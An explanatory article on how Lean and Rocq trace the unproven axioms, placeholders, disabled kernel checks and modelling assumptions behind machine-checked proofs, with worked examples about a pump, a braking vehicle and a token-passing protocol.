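# Tracking which unproven axioms and assumptions a machine-checked proof depends on

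## What a machine-checked proof takes for granted

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks proofs, which people write in a formal language along with the definitions and statements they rely on. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known proof assistants. Mathematicians use them to check arguments too long for a referee to follow with confidence, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification.

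Every machine-checked proof starts from something unproven, such as a principle of logic, a lemma the author has put off proving, or a claim about hardware that logic alone cannot establish. A proof assistant can print an assumption report, which lists the unproven items a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. How much the report reveals depends on what the assumptions are and how the author wrote them down.

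### What the kernel checks

People rarely write a formal proof in full. They call tactics, which are commands that fill in steps automatically, and many now let a language model choose the tactics. Neither the tactics nor the model has to be trustworthy, because a small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, accepts or rejects the result. The Rocq manual describes the usual arrangement, in which tactics build a "proof term", a formal object whose type corresponds to the theorem's statement, and the kernel confirms that the term has that type. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, because it can be checked without knowing whether a human, a tactic or an AI found it.

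*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two main ways to keep the trusted part of a system small. The system can store the whole low-level proof so that an independent program can recheck it. Or, as in Isabelle, it can let only the kernel's functions create theorems, so that no other code in the program can forge one.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it has checked only that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. It takes those declarations as given. Lean's editor shows a double blue check mark beside a theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted. Lean's manual therefore separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, credits Pollack (1998) with dividing trust in a checked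 proof into a formal part, whether the system's rules yield the statement, and an informal part, whether the statement means what people take it to mean. A small program can settle the formal part, but the reader has to judge the informal part.

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the same manual, includes an example that declares a plainly false proposition as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in the next line. The kernel correctly accepts the derivation, because 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom.

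### What a proof can start from

| Term | Meaning | One-line example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A name for something built from existing parts | `def double (n : Nat) : Nat := 2 * n` |
| Axiom | A statement or object declared without a proof or definition | `axiom rh : RiemannHypothesis` |
| Hypothesis | A condition written into a theorem's own statement | the part `(h : 0 < n)` in `theorem pos (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : n ≠ 0` |
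| Placeholder | A command that closes an unfinished proof so that work can go on | `theorem later : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry` |
| Modelling postulate | A claim about the real system that a formal model takes as given | "The pump delivers at least 3 litres a second." |

A hypothesis is part of its theorem's statement, so anyone who wants to apply `pos` to a particular number must first prove that the number is positive. Once someone has declared an axiom, every later proof can use it without proving it, and a reader who looks only at a theorem's statement will not see it. A placeholder has the same effect as an axiom. The main difference is that the author intends to replace it with a proof later.

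Definitions are safer than axioms in that naming an existing construction cannot make 2 = 5 provable, but they can still describe the world badly. For example, a function called `pumpRate` that always returns 3 is a valid definition even if the real pump's rate varies.

The other entries in the table (definitions, axioms, hypotheses and placeholders) are forms that a proof assistant recognises. "Modelling postulate" describes what a claim is about, and such a claim can take several of those forms. An engineer might enter the pump's rate as an axiom, as a hypothesis, or as a number inside a definition. The kernel handles each according to its form, regardless of what it describes.

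### Proving that no bad state is reachable

To prove a system safe, engineers first write a formal model of it. The model defines the system's possible states (each a full description of the system at one moment), the states it may start in, and the allowed transitions between states. The engineers then mark some states as bad and prove that no sequence of allowed transitions leads from a starting state to a bad one.

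*Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand, in which a dealer and two players pass tokens. The state consists of four true-or-false facts: whether the protocol is active, and whether the dealer, the first player and the second player each hold a token. At the start, the second player holds none. If the protocol is active, the dealer can hand a token to the first player. The first player can always hand one to the second. If the protocol is inactive, the dealer can pick up a new token. A state is bad if the dealer and both players all hold tokens.

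A state that is not bad can lead to a bad one. If the protocol is inactive and both players hold tokens but the dealer does not, the dealer's next pick-up produces a bad state. The proof therefore has to show that this earlier state never arises, which requires an inductive invariant, meaning a property that holds at the start and that every transition preserves. One such invariant is that either the protocol is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has no token. It holds at the start because the second player has no token. The dealer's hand-over always leaves the protocol active and the dealer without a token. The first player's hand-over leaves the first player without one. A pick-up happens only when the protocol is inactive, so the invariant guarantees that some player lacks a token, and the pick-up does not change which players hold tokens. No bad state satisfies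 the invariant, so no bad state is reachable.

A kernel can check every step of that argument, but the argument depends on an easily missed feature of the model, which is that an active protocol stays active forever. If a real protocol could switch off in the middle of a game, it could do so after both players had tokens, and the dealer could then pick up another. The property holds in the model because no transition switches an active protocol off, and nobody declared it as an axiom.

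Vehicles and robots need richer models because they keep moving between the controller's decisions. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, combined discrete control choices with differential equations for the motion, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that their robot never collides with a stationary obstacle. They left the physical limits as symbols, so the theorem covers every choice of values, but anyone applying it to a particular robot still has to supply values that hold for that robot. For moving obstacles, they also assume a known upper bound on the obstacle's speed. They acknowledge that the method can show that the model has no bugs, but not whether the model is realistic.

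### Why the model's claims stay outside the proof

A proof assistant works on formal text and has no access to roads, brakes or memory chips. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of security proofs, distinguishes deductive statements, which follow from axioms and rules and concern abstractions, from inductive statements, which rest on observation and concern the world. "Inductive" here means empirical and is unrelated to the invariants above. A proof is deductive and a claim that a real machine is safe is inductive, so a proof alone never establishes the claim.

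Their example is row-hammer, an attack that changes one part of a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing another. Formal models of software usually represent memory so that a cell changes only when the program writes to it. Row-hammer violates this assumption. The proof is still valid because it is about the model, but anyone relying on the real machine has good reason to worry. As in the token game, the assumption that failed was implicit in how the model represented things.

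Whether such a mismatch matters also depends on the property being proved. Murray and van Oorschot examined a roughly 7,000-line formal model of ARM processors that represents certain values the chip's manual leaves "UNKNOWN" as a single fixed constant. One could almost certainly use this model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, but the proof would be worthless as evidence about actual chips. Murray and van Oorschot judged the mismatch probably harmless for the isolation properties that the model's users had proved.

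*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that in an open and changing world, a more detailed model generally cannot close the gap between model and reality. Any formal description of the environment is itself a model, so adding detail moves the model's boundary without showing that nothing important lies beyond it. The paper allows exceptions for tightly bounded systems, which would not include a vehicle on a public road. For an 8-bit adder under fixed Boolean rules, a model can represent everything relevant to whether the sum is correct, though questions of timing or heat would reopen the gap.

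Good projects therefore publish what they assume. *What the Proofs Assume* does this for seL4, an operating-system core with an Isabelle proof that reaches down to its C code. The developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM are correct and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. They leave some 1,200 lines of boot code out of the proof. Some of the hardware assumptions are stated formally in the proofs. On one point about virtual memory, however, the developers concede that readers have to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions, because the machine-checked proof does not ensure that they did.

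A list like this lets a reviewer concentrate on a few claims instead of reading thousands of lines of code. But somebody still has to check those claims against evidence about the real system. This is called validation, and *Computational Logic* (2017) describes it as complementary to formal proof, with methods that range from professional judgement to systematic testing.

### A braking rate that nobody measured

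An engineer wants a proof that a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s will stop before it reaches an obstacle 30 m ahead, and asks a language model to write the formal model. The request doesn't mention how hard the vehicle can brake, so the language model supplies a rate of 8 m/s², although nobody has measured the brakes. At that rate the vehicle stops with room to spare, and the kernel accepts the proof.

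This setting is standard in the verification of physical systems. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses a one-dimensional vehicle that must stop before an obstacle, with a constant for the braking rate, and attributes the example to Platzer, who co-wrote the robot proofs above. A more elaborate model could derive a braking rate of 8 m/s² from the friction between tyre and road, but it would then depend on an unmeasured friction coefficient (about 0.8).

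Some evidence suggests that language models invent parts of the formal models they write. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models with players, states, actions and transition probabilities. Of 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference model. The more common error was added structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 introduced bids from 0 to 3, although the case explicitly ruled out invented bid amounts. The low match rate probably overstates the problem, since the comparison also counts legitimate differences in the level of detail as mismatches, and the researchers did not measure the effect on any later safety analysis. Still, passing the audit was clearly weak evidence that a formal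 model was faithful.

The usual precautions do not fully cover the braking example. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them. In the strictest check, a person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This check assumes that the trusted file is right. In the braking example, the language model also wrote the model of the vehicle, so the doubtful number may well be in the part that the check assumes is right.

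### Four questions about an assumption

Someone who receives the braking proof can ask four separate things about the 8 m/s²:

- Does it appear in the assumption report?
- Who introduced it, when, and on what grounds? The record of this is the assumption's provenance.
- Is it consistent with everything else that the proof takes as given?
- Is it true of this vehicle, on the roads where it will drive?

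Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, an engineer may have measured the rate carefully but written it where no report will show it, or a report may list the rate without showing that a language model chose it.

Consistency and truth are especially easy to confuse. A braking rate of 8 m/s² is consistent with the rest of the model, but so are 3 and 12, so consistency does not show which rate is correct. Inconsistency is still a serious fault, because contradictory assumptions prove anything, and Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. Other tools sometimes can. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a work on detecting subverted compilers, uses a program called mace4 to show that the assumptions of each of three proofs are consistent, by constructing a mathematical structure that satisfies them all. It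 has to argue informally that the assumptions also model the real world adequately, partly from the insight gained by writing the proofs.

Assumption reports are meant to show whether a theorem depends on a particular unproven assumption. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle compile these reports differently, and they do not count the same things as assumptions.

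## How Lean traces a theorem back to its axioms

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists the axioms the theorem depends on, or reports that there are none. The editor's blue double check mark can't replace this command, because it also appears beside a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma, as Lean's manual warns. Lean represents an unfinished proof as a use of a special axiom, so `#print axioms` lists that axiom even when the theorem depends on the unfinished proof only through other results.

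### The search

In Lean, a constant is any named declaration, such as a theorem, definition, data type or axiom. Each constant has a type, and a theorem's type is its statement. Theorems and definitions also have a value, which is the proof term or the body of the definition, but axioms have no value.

To find which axioms a theorem depends on, Lean looks up every constant in the theorem's type and proof term, then every constant in the types and values of those constants, and so on until it finds no new ones. It keeps only the constants that were declared as axioms.

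This has a short recursive definition. Let used(c) be the set of constants that occur in the type or value of c, a set that Lean's programming interface has a function to compute. Ax(c), the set of axioms behind c, is then:

```
Ax(c) = {c} ∪ (union of Ax(d) for every d in used(c))    if c is an axiom
Ax(c) =       (union of Ax(d) for every d in used(c))    otherwise
```

For a data type, used(c) also includes the constructors, which are the basic functions that build its values. Their types mention the data type in turn, so the definition can run in a circle. Mathematically, Ax then stands for the smallest sets that satisfy these equations. A program gets the same answer by refusing to visit any constant twice:

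```
collectAxioms(start):
    visited = empty set
    axioms  = empty list
    visit(start)
    return axioms

visit(c):
    if c is in visited: stop
    add c to visited
    if c is an axiom: add c to axioms
    for each d in used(c): visit(d)
```

The code that Lean used before version 4.30 has the same structure. Its `collectAxioms` starts with an empty set called `visited` and an empty array called `axioms`, runs a recursive function on the theorem's name, and returns the array. The visited set also saves a lot of work, since thousands of results may share one basic lemma. The search can still be slow. Dillies (2024) asked in *Tracking axioms* for a way to find the unfinished lemmas behind a large theorem, and Henrik Böving replied with a similar search in a few dozen lines of Lean. He warned that it takes a great deal of computation for a theorem deep inside Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics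 library.

After adding an axiom to the list, Lean must also search the axiom's type, which may mention further axioms. An earlier version of `collectAxioms` failed to do this, and the release notes in the Lean Language Reference list the fix as change #8842. Before the fix, some theorems had incomplete axiom lists even though the kernel had checked their proofs correctly.

The search goes through definitions without listing them, and it does not list hypotheses because they are not constants. A modelling assumption written as a definition or a hypothesis therefore does not appear in the list.

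### Four declarations by hand

The following file describes a pump whose exact rate nobody specifies:

```lean
axiom pumpRate : Nat
axiom pumpRate_min : 3 ≤ pumpRate

theorem above_two : 2 ≤ pumpRate :=
  Nat.le_trans (Nat.le_succ 2) pumpRate_min

theorem not_stalled : 1 ≤ pumpRate :=
  Nat.le_trans (Nat.le_succ 1) above_two
```

The library lemma `Nat.le_succ 2` proves that 2 ≤ 3, and `Nat.le_trans` chains two inequalities. Neither depends on any axiom, so the trace below leaves out library constants. It starts from `not_stalled`.

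| Constant visited | Found in its type | Found in its proof | Axioms so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `not_stalled` | `pumpRate` | `pumpRate`, `above_two` | none |
| `pumpRate` | nothing | no proof | `pumpRate` |
| `above_two` | `pumpRate` | `pumpRate`, `pumpRate_min` | `pumpRate` |
| `pumpRate_min` | `pumpRate` | no proof | `pumpRate`, `pumpRate_min` |

The search stops because every remaining name is already in the visited set. `#print axioms not_stalled` then lists `pumpRate` and `pumpRate_min`. The proof of `not_stalled` doesn't refer to `pumpRate_min` directly but depends on it through `above_two`.

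The two axioms play different roles. Without `pumpRate`, nobody could even write the statement `1 ≤ pumpRate`, whereas `pumpRate_min` is there only to prove it. Lean prints both in one list without distinguishing them. A user who wants to tell them apart can give the bare statement a name and ask about that:

```lean
def NotStalled : Prop := 1 ≤ pumpRate
#print axioms NotStalled
```

This lists `pumpRate` alone. Any axiom that appears for the theorem but not for its statement came in through the proof.

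Removing an axiom from a theorem's statement means proving a different theorem, but a new proof of the same theorem may avoid an axiom that only the old proof used. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), which formalises a logical argument for the existence of God, therefore treats each list of axioms as an upper bound on what the theorem requires. One of its proofs at first depended on the assumption that at least one individual exists, only because Lean's automatic simplifier used it. Others assumed that every possible world is accessible from itself, although the corresponding Isabelle proofs needed only a symmetry condition. `#print axioms` exposed these dependencies, and new proofs removed them. A doubtful axiom listed for a safety theorem may also turn out to be unnecessary.

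### The seven standard axioms

Lean comes with seven axioms, which Lean's manual lists with their exact types.

| Axiom | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two propositions that imply each other are equal. |
| `Classical.choice` | Given a proof that a type has at least one element, it supplies an element. |
| `Quot.sound` | If a relation holds between two elements, they become equal in the quotient, the type formed by merging related elements. |
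| `sorryAx` | Every type has an element, and so every statement has a proof. Lean uses it for `sorry` and unfinished proofs. |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | The trivial statement `True`. Its presence in a list records trust in the compiler. |
| `Lean.ofReduceBool` | If compiled code evaluates a true-or-false expression to some result, the expression equals that result. |
| `Lean.ofReduceNat` | The same for expressions that evaluate to natural numbers. |

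Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies freely on the first three. The law of excluded middle, which says that every proposition is either true or false, depends on all three. Proving that "P or False" equals P requires only `propext`, and defining a function that adds three to a number requires no axioms.

In most serious developments, almost every declaration depends on the same three standard Lean axioms. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) includes a scan of 175 declarations, of which 154 depend on exactly these three, 10 on one or two of them, and 11 on none. A reader therefore learns very little about a theorem's subject from a list that contains only these three axioms. Such a list does rule out unfinished proofs and axioms that the project has added.

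### Reading a list with a project's own axiom

According to the manual, the three mathematical axioms are harmless, `sorryAx` means that something is unfinished, and any axiom from outside the standard set makes the theorem only as sound as that axiom. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a Lean development for systems built on language models, publishes output of this kind:

```
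'VerifiedEmbedding.EmbeddingSensitivityCertificate' depends on axioms:
 [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, ParaphraseOracle]
```

The list doesn't include `sorryAx`, so this declaration doesn't depend on any unfinished proof. The last entry, `ParaphraseOracle`, is an axiom the project added. The paper sorts such axioms into mathematical results still to be proved, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements that a machine-learning model or a person has to supply. This one presumably belongs in the last group.

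The output gives only the axiom's name, which its author can choose freely. `#check ParaphraseOracle` displays its type, which is the statement being assumed. In the pump example, an author could have named the second axiom `basic_arithmetic`, and the list would have looked more harmless even though the assumption was the same.

### One axiom for each native computation

Some proofs require a long calculation, which the kernel can do, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead runs the calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer. In the manual's example, the tactic proves that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500.

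Native evaluation is faster, but it makes the proof depend on Lean's compiler, which is far larger than the kernel, and on annotations that make Lean run substitute code in place of a definition. If the substitute and the definition disagree, native evaluation can prove a false statement.

Up to version 4.28, such proofs rested on the shared axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and `Lean.trustCompiler` appeared in their lists. Version 4.29 changed this. The tactic now runs the computation and, if the answer is "true", declares a new axiom that asserts just that result. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the change with the list for one theorem before and after:

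```
before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
         Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
after:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
         bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The old list showed only that at least one proof among the theorem's dependencies relied on compiled code, not how many such computations there were. The new entry includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and a user can click it in the editor to see where the tactic created it. `#check` displays the exact claim. In the manual's example, anyone who knows the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 can confirm the claim without trusting the compiler.

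The change makes it easier to inspect what users must trust, but doesn't reduce it. The tactic in Breitner's example, `bv_decide`, solves problems about fixed-width binary numbers using an outside solver. As Kim Morrison pointed out in the same discussion, users don't have to trust the solver, because Lean code verifies the certificate it returns. They do have to trust that code. A theorem with many native computations now also has a long list of generated names, and an auditor who wants to check them all must still do so one by one.

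The developers have deprecated the old mechanism and plan to remove it, but code that calls it directly still adds `Lean.trustCompiler` to the list of axioms.

### Making the build fail when the list changes

A list that someone inspected in March may be out of date by June, because a colleague has rewritten a lemma or a library has released an update. Lean's `#guard_msgs` command guards against this. The user writes the expected output in a comment, and Lean raises an error if the actual output differs:

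```lean
/-- info: 'not_stalled' depends on axioms: [pumpRate, pumpRate_min] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms not_stalled
```

If a later edit makes `above_two` depend on an unfinished lemma, `sorryAx` appears in the output, the comparison fails, and the build fails. The build also fails if an axiom disappears from the output, which is a minor nuisance but forces someone to look at the new list. The manual recommends this setup for catching axioms introduced through other projects' libraries.

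The comparison covers only names, so it misses a change in what an axiom asserts. If someone changes `pumpRate_min` to `300 ≤ pumpRate` and adjusts the proof of `above_two` to match, the list stays the same and the build succeeds, although the theorem now depends on a much stronger claim about the pump. A second guard around `#check pumpRate_min`, whose output includes the inequality, would catch the edit.

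`#print axioms` is also limited to one name at a time. Brasca (2025) ran into this while formalising synthetic differential geometry, a theory that conflicts with classical logic. He needed to be sure that nothing in the project used `Classical.choice`, and another user referred him to an option in nanoda, an independent proof checker for Lean.

A project can also include its own audit. The one in *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) runs during the normal build and inspects all 6,709 declarations in one part of the project, including private ones. The build fails if any of them depends on an axiom outside the mathematical trio. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a narrower audit, which calls `collectAxioms` on selected theorems and stops the build if a theorem's axiom list differs from the expected one. Its developers rely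 on other checks and on human review for assumptions that enter as hypotheses.

### Why the command stopped working inside modules

For a while, `#print axioms` did not work in files that used Lean's module system. The command searches for axioms by reading proofs, but a module can hide its internal details from the files that import it. An importing file may therefore have access to a theorem's statement without its proof.

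Robin Arnez explained the difficulty in *theorem vs axiom elaborating difference* (2026), a forum thread that Mayorov started. Mayorov wanted to find out whether a computer-generated proof used a particular theorem, and he planned to redeclare the theorem as an axiom and look for it in the list. Arnez replied that under the module system Lean already stores imported theorems as axioms. With the existing code, the command would have reported every imported theorem and every definition whose body the module kept hidden, so the developers had made it return an error instead. An earlier edition of Lean's manual suggested working around this by importing the module into an ordinary file and running the command there.

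Lean 4.30, released on 26 May 2026, restored the command. According to *Lean 4.30.0 (2026-05-26)*, the release note in the Lean Language Reference, change #13117 computes the axiom dependencies when Lean saves a module's compiled `.olean` file, while the proofs are still available. The set Ax(c) is the same as before, and Lean's documentation still describes `collectAxioms` as collecting every axiom that a constant transitively uses. But part of the search now happens earlier, so a report about an imported theorem presumably depends on information an earlier build stored.

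### Stricter checks

Users disagree about whether `#print axioms` belongs to the trusted base, the code that must be correct for a proof to count. In May 2025, Wieser (2025) asked for an option in an existing proof checker to reject non-standard axioms. The developer of another checker replied that his tool already did this with Lean's own collection function, and a third user objected that the function was unreliable. Rute (2025) argued that a checker should not rely on `#print axioms` or `collectAxioms`, because they are user-interface code and may contain bugs, unless the developers hold them to the same standard as the kernel. He wanted a checker to report the axioms for each declaration rather than ban them all, since some people have legitimate uses for them.

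The bug behind change #8842 supports Rute's caution, because it omitted axioms from the list without affecting the kernel's check of the proof. Among colleagues working in good faith, though, such bugs are a much smaller risk than stray axioms and lemmas someone forgot to prove, which the command is good at finding. The manual similarly recommends stricter checks when there is more reason for distrust.

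| Check | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check mark | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported libraries contain no unsound axioms, and their authors are honest |
| `#print axioms` | Unfinished proofs and custom axioms show up anywhere among the dependencies | The authors of the imported libraries are honest |
| lean4checker | The kernel checks the stored proofs again | No author is cunning enough to corrupt the stored files or change what a statement means |
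| comparator | A separate tool compares the statement with a trusted copy and limits the axioms | The trusted copy is right and the sandbox is secure |

lean4checker reads the proofs that Lean saved during the build and replays them through the kernel. This catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of checked results, as well as tactics that add a theorem without having it checked. comparator is the tool behind the manual's strictest check, the comparison with a trusted file. It builds the submission in a sandbox and makes the comparison outside, where malicious code in the submission cannot interfere. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* shows a setting called `permitted_axioms`, and the tool rejects a proof that uses any axiom not on that list. It then replays the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants a second opinion, through nanoda. A project such as the pump example would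 have to put `pumpRate` and `pumpRate_min` on the permitted list, and comparator has no way to judge whether they belong there.

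## What Rocq's Print Assumptions reports

Rocq's counterpart to `#print axioms` is `Print Assumptions`, which, according to the Rocq Prover manual, displays the axioms, parameters and variables that one or more theorems or definitions depend on. A parameter is an object declared without a definition, such as an unspecified pump rate. A variable is similar but lasts only until the end of its section, a marked stretch of a file. The command also reports places where someone switched off one of the kernel's checks.

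The pump example might look like this in Rocq, with one lemma unfinished:

```coq
From Stdlib Require Import Lia.

Parameter pumpRate : nat.
Axiom pumpRate_min : 3 <= pumpRate.

Lemma above_two : 2 <= pumpRate.
Admitted.

Theorem not_stalled : 1 <= pumpRate.
Proof. pose proof above_two. lia. Qed.
```

Rocq's placeholder, `Admitted`, discards any partial proof and declares the statement as an axiom. `Print Assumptions not_stalled` therefore lists `pumpRate : nat` and `above_two : 2 <= pumpRate`. It doesn't list `pumpRate_min`, because no proof in the file uses that axiom yet. A finished proof of `above_two` would use it, so finishing a proof can add entries to a report as well as remove them.

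Rocq has no equivalent of Lean's `sorryAx`, so a reader cannot tell from the report whether `above_two` is an unfinished lemma or an axiom declared on purpose. But the report names the lemma, so readers don't have to search for the gap. It also prints each item's type beside its name, so the output changes if someone strengthens an axiom without renaming it.

### Checks that a user can switch off

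The kernel sometimes rejects a definition that its author believes is sound. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019) added commands to Coq 8.11 that switch off three of the kernel's checks. The current manual also describes an attribute that does this for a single declaration. With a check off, the kernel accepts the definition without verifying what that check covers, so `Print Assumptions` reports the exception as an assumption.

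| Check | What it normally ensures | What the author assumes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard checking | Recursive functions make their calls on smaller inputs, so they terminate | The function cannot run in a circle and "prove" something false |
| Positivity checking | A data type's constructors do not refer to the type in a way that allows circular arguments | The type is harmless anyway |
| Universe checking | Types belong to a hierarchy of levels, so that no type contains itself | Nothing in the proof exploits a paradox of self-containing types |

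The manual shows how much depends on guard checking with one line, entered after switching the check off:

```coq
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : False := f n.
```

The function `f` is declared to return a proof of `False` for any number `n`, but it just calls itself on the same `n` forever. Rocq now accepts `f 0` as a proof of `False`, from which anything follows.

In the same session, the manual defines the Ackermann function, which does terminate, in a form that guard checking would reject. The report for it reads "ackermann is assumed to be guarded". A version with one recursive function nested inside another passes the check. So such an entry shows that the kernel skipped a check, not that the function is faulty. The report leaves out `f` because the Ackermann function does not use it.

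A data type that fails the positivity check can do the same damage:

```coq
Unset Positivity Checking.
Inductive Bad : Type := mk : (Bad -> False) -> Bad.
Definition no (b : Bad) : False := match b with mk g => g b end.
Definition oops : False := no (mk no).
```

An element of `Bad` wraps a function that turns any element of `Bad` into a proof of `False`. The function `no` takes an element of `Bad`, unwraps its function, and applies that function to the same element. Wrapping `no` gives an element of `Bad`, and applying `no` to that element gives a proof of `False`.

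The manual warns that switching off guard or positivity checking can make Rocq's logic inconsistent, and that switching off universe checking does make it inconsistent. A particular theorem may still have a sound proof, but its author has to argue for that separately.

Definitional UIP is instead off by default, and switching it on adds a rule to the kernel. UIP stands for "uniqueness of identity proofs", the principle that any two proofs of the same equation are equal. The added rule lets the kernel use a form of this principle automatically when it compares terms. UIP does not follow from Rocq's ordinary rules, so a data type that relies on definitional UIP adds an assumption.

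The last kind of entry concerns indices, values that can differ between elements of a family of types, such as the length in a type of fixed-length lists. A setting called `Indices Matter`, also off by default, makes Rocq count the types of indices when it computes a data type's level in the universe hierarchy. A type declared with the setting off may sit at a lower level than this stricter rule allows. `Print Assumptions` normally reports such a type only if the setting is on when the user runs the command. The programming interface in Rocq Prover's *package rocq-runtime*, for version 9.2, has five kinds of axiom entry, and the newer interface in Rocq Prover's *Printer* adds a sixth for indices.

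### Assumptions from an imported file's settings

Other settings, such as the command-line option `-impredicative-set`, apply to a whole session. In Rocq, `Set` is the universe for ordinary data types, such as numbers and lists. By default, a type that quantifies over everything in `Set`, such as `forall A : Set, A -> A`, belongs to a higher universe. The option lets it belong to `Set`. This stronger rule counts as an assumption because it contradicts some combinations of classical axioms.

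Suppose someone compiles a library with that option, and a colleague imports the library into a session without the option. By default, `Print Assumptions` uses only the current session's setting, so its report on a theorem that uses the library doesn't mention impredicativity. The colleague can enter `Set Printing All Assumptions` to make the command also consider the settings under which Rocq checked each dependency. The report then shows that the library definition assumes an impredicative `Set`.

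The flag also covers disabled universe checking, inductive types that rely on indices not mattering, and rewrite rules, which are computation rules that users add to the kernel. It is probably newer than version 9.2, which Rocq Prover's *Release of Rocq 9.2.0* (2026) announced on 30 March, because the 9.2 changelog doesn't mention it and only the later interface, in Rocq Prover's *Assumptions*, returns "theory assumptions" separately from the other items.

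### "Closed under the global context"

If `Print Assumptions` has nothing to list, it prints "Closed under the global context". Many Rocq theorems get this message because Rocq's core logic doesn't include the law of excluded middle, and users who want it import it as an axiom.

Like an empty list in Lean, the message doesn't rule out hypotheses or doubtful definitions.

The message "Closed under the global context" also doesn't rule out errors in the kernel. In the source code for version 8.16, in the Coq Development Team's *package coq*, `Print Assumptions` reads a setting stored with the declaration to determine whether to report a skipped guard check, and doesn't repeat the check itself. The Rocq Prover changelog for version 9.1 lists three fixes to guard checking, each for an error that made the logic inconsistent. Before those fixes, someone could presumably have proved `False` with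 guard checking on and still received the message.

Unlike Lean's report, Rocq's does not show when a proof uses fast computation. Rocq's `native_compute` compiles an expression to machine code, so a proof that relies on it depends on a compiler. Rocq marks the step in the proof term, but the search in version 8.16 ignores the mark. The report does list Rocq's built-in machine integers and floating-point numbers as axioms, because OCaml code implements them and they have no definition inside the logic.

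### The dependency graph

Rocq traces a theorem's dependencies much as Lean does, but also keeps the items that skipped a check.

The search looks inside both opaque proofs and sealed modules. Ending a proof with `Qed` makes it opaque, so later proofs can use the theorem but not look inside its proof. A sealed module is a named group of declarations behind an interface that shows only names and types. From outside, every function in a sealed module looks like an axiom, so the search looks up the hidden implementation. Debian's *bug_17273.v*, a test file from Coq's source code, seals a function `M.f` whose definition is the library axiom of functional extensionality (two functions are equal if they agree on every input). An accurate report names that axiom, not `M.f`.

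During the search, Rocq records which items each item uses directly, producing a graph that contains more information than the printed list. If `above_two` had a finished proof from `pumpRate_min`, the list for `not_stalled` would contain `pumpRate` and `pumpRate_min`, but the graph would also show that `not_stalled` depends on `pumpRate_min` through `above_two`. An engineer who doubts an axiom could follow the links backwards to find every result that depends on it, or forwards to find the lemma whose proof needs replacing.

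`Print Assumptions` doesn't display these links, but other programs can get them through Rocq's programming interface, as the plugins paramcoq and metarocq already do. The 8.16 code also records each gap filled by an axiom of an empty type, such as `False`, including the theorem and the statement that the axiom was used to prove. This is useful because some projects fill many gaps with a single axiom of this kind. Gallego Arias's code in *package coq-serapi*, which makes the report available to other software as structured data, prints these records after "used in".

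### Listing definitions as well

Three related commands also list items that have a definition or a proof. The following file includes the braking rate, 8 m/s², as an ordinary definition. A vehicle can stop in time if the square of its speed is at most twice the braking rate times the distance. Here the square of the speed is 400 and the limit is 480, so the vehicle can stop in time.

```coq
Definition rate : nat := 8.

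Definition has_room (speed distance : nat) : bool :=
  Nat.leb (speed * speed) (2 * rate * distance).

Theorem stops : has_room 20 30 = true.
Proof. exact (eq_refl (has_room 20 30)). Qed.
```

| Command, followed by `stops` | What it adds to the assumptions | Does it list `rate`? |
|---|---|---|
| `Print Assumptions` | Nothing | No |
| `Print Opaque Dependencies` | Opaque constants, mostly theorems | No |
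| `Print Transparent Dependencies` | Transparent constants, mostly definitions | Yes |
| `Print All Dependencies` | Opaque and transparent constants | Yes |

`Print Assumptions` reports that `stops` is closed under the global context, even though the theorem depends entirely on `rate`, an unmeasured number. `Print All Dependencies` lists `rate`, along with `has_room` and the library functions for arithmetic. In a large project, a doubtful definition may be one entry among thousands. The output also gives only the type, `rate : nat`, so the reader has to enter `Print rate` to see that the value is 8.

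Even the longest of these lists can omit a modelling choice. Rocq's interface has entries for variables, axioms, and opaque and transparent constants, but not for ordinary data types. Engineers often write a system's transitions as a data type with one constructor for each allowed move. In the token game, they would then encode the assumption that an active protocol stays active by leaving out a constructor, and none of the four commands would reveal the omission.

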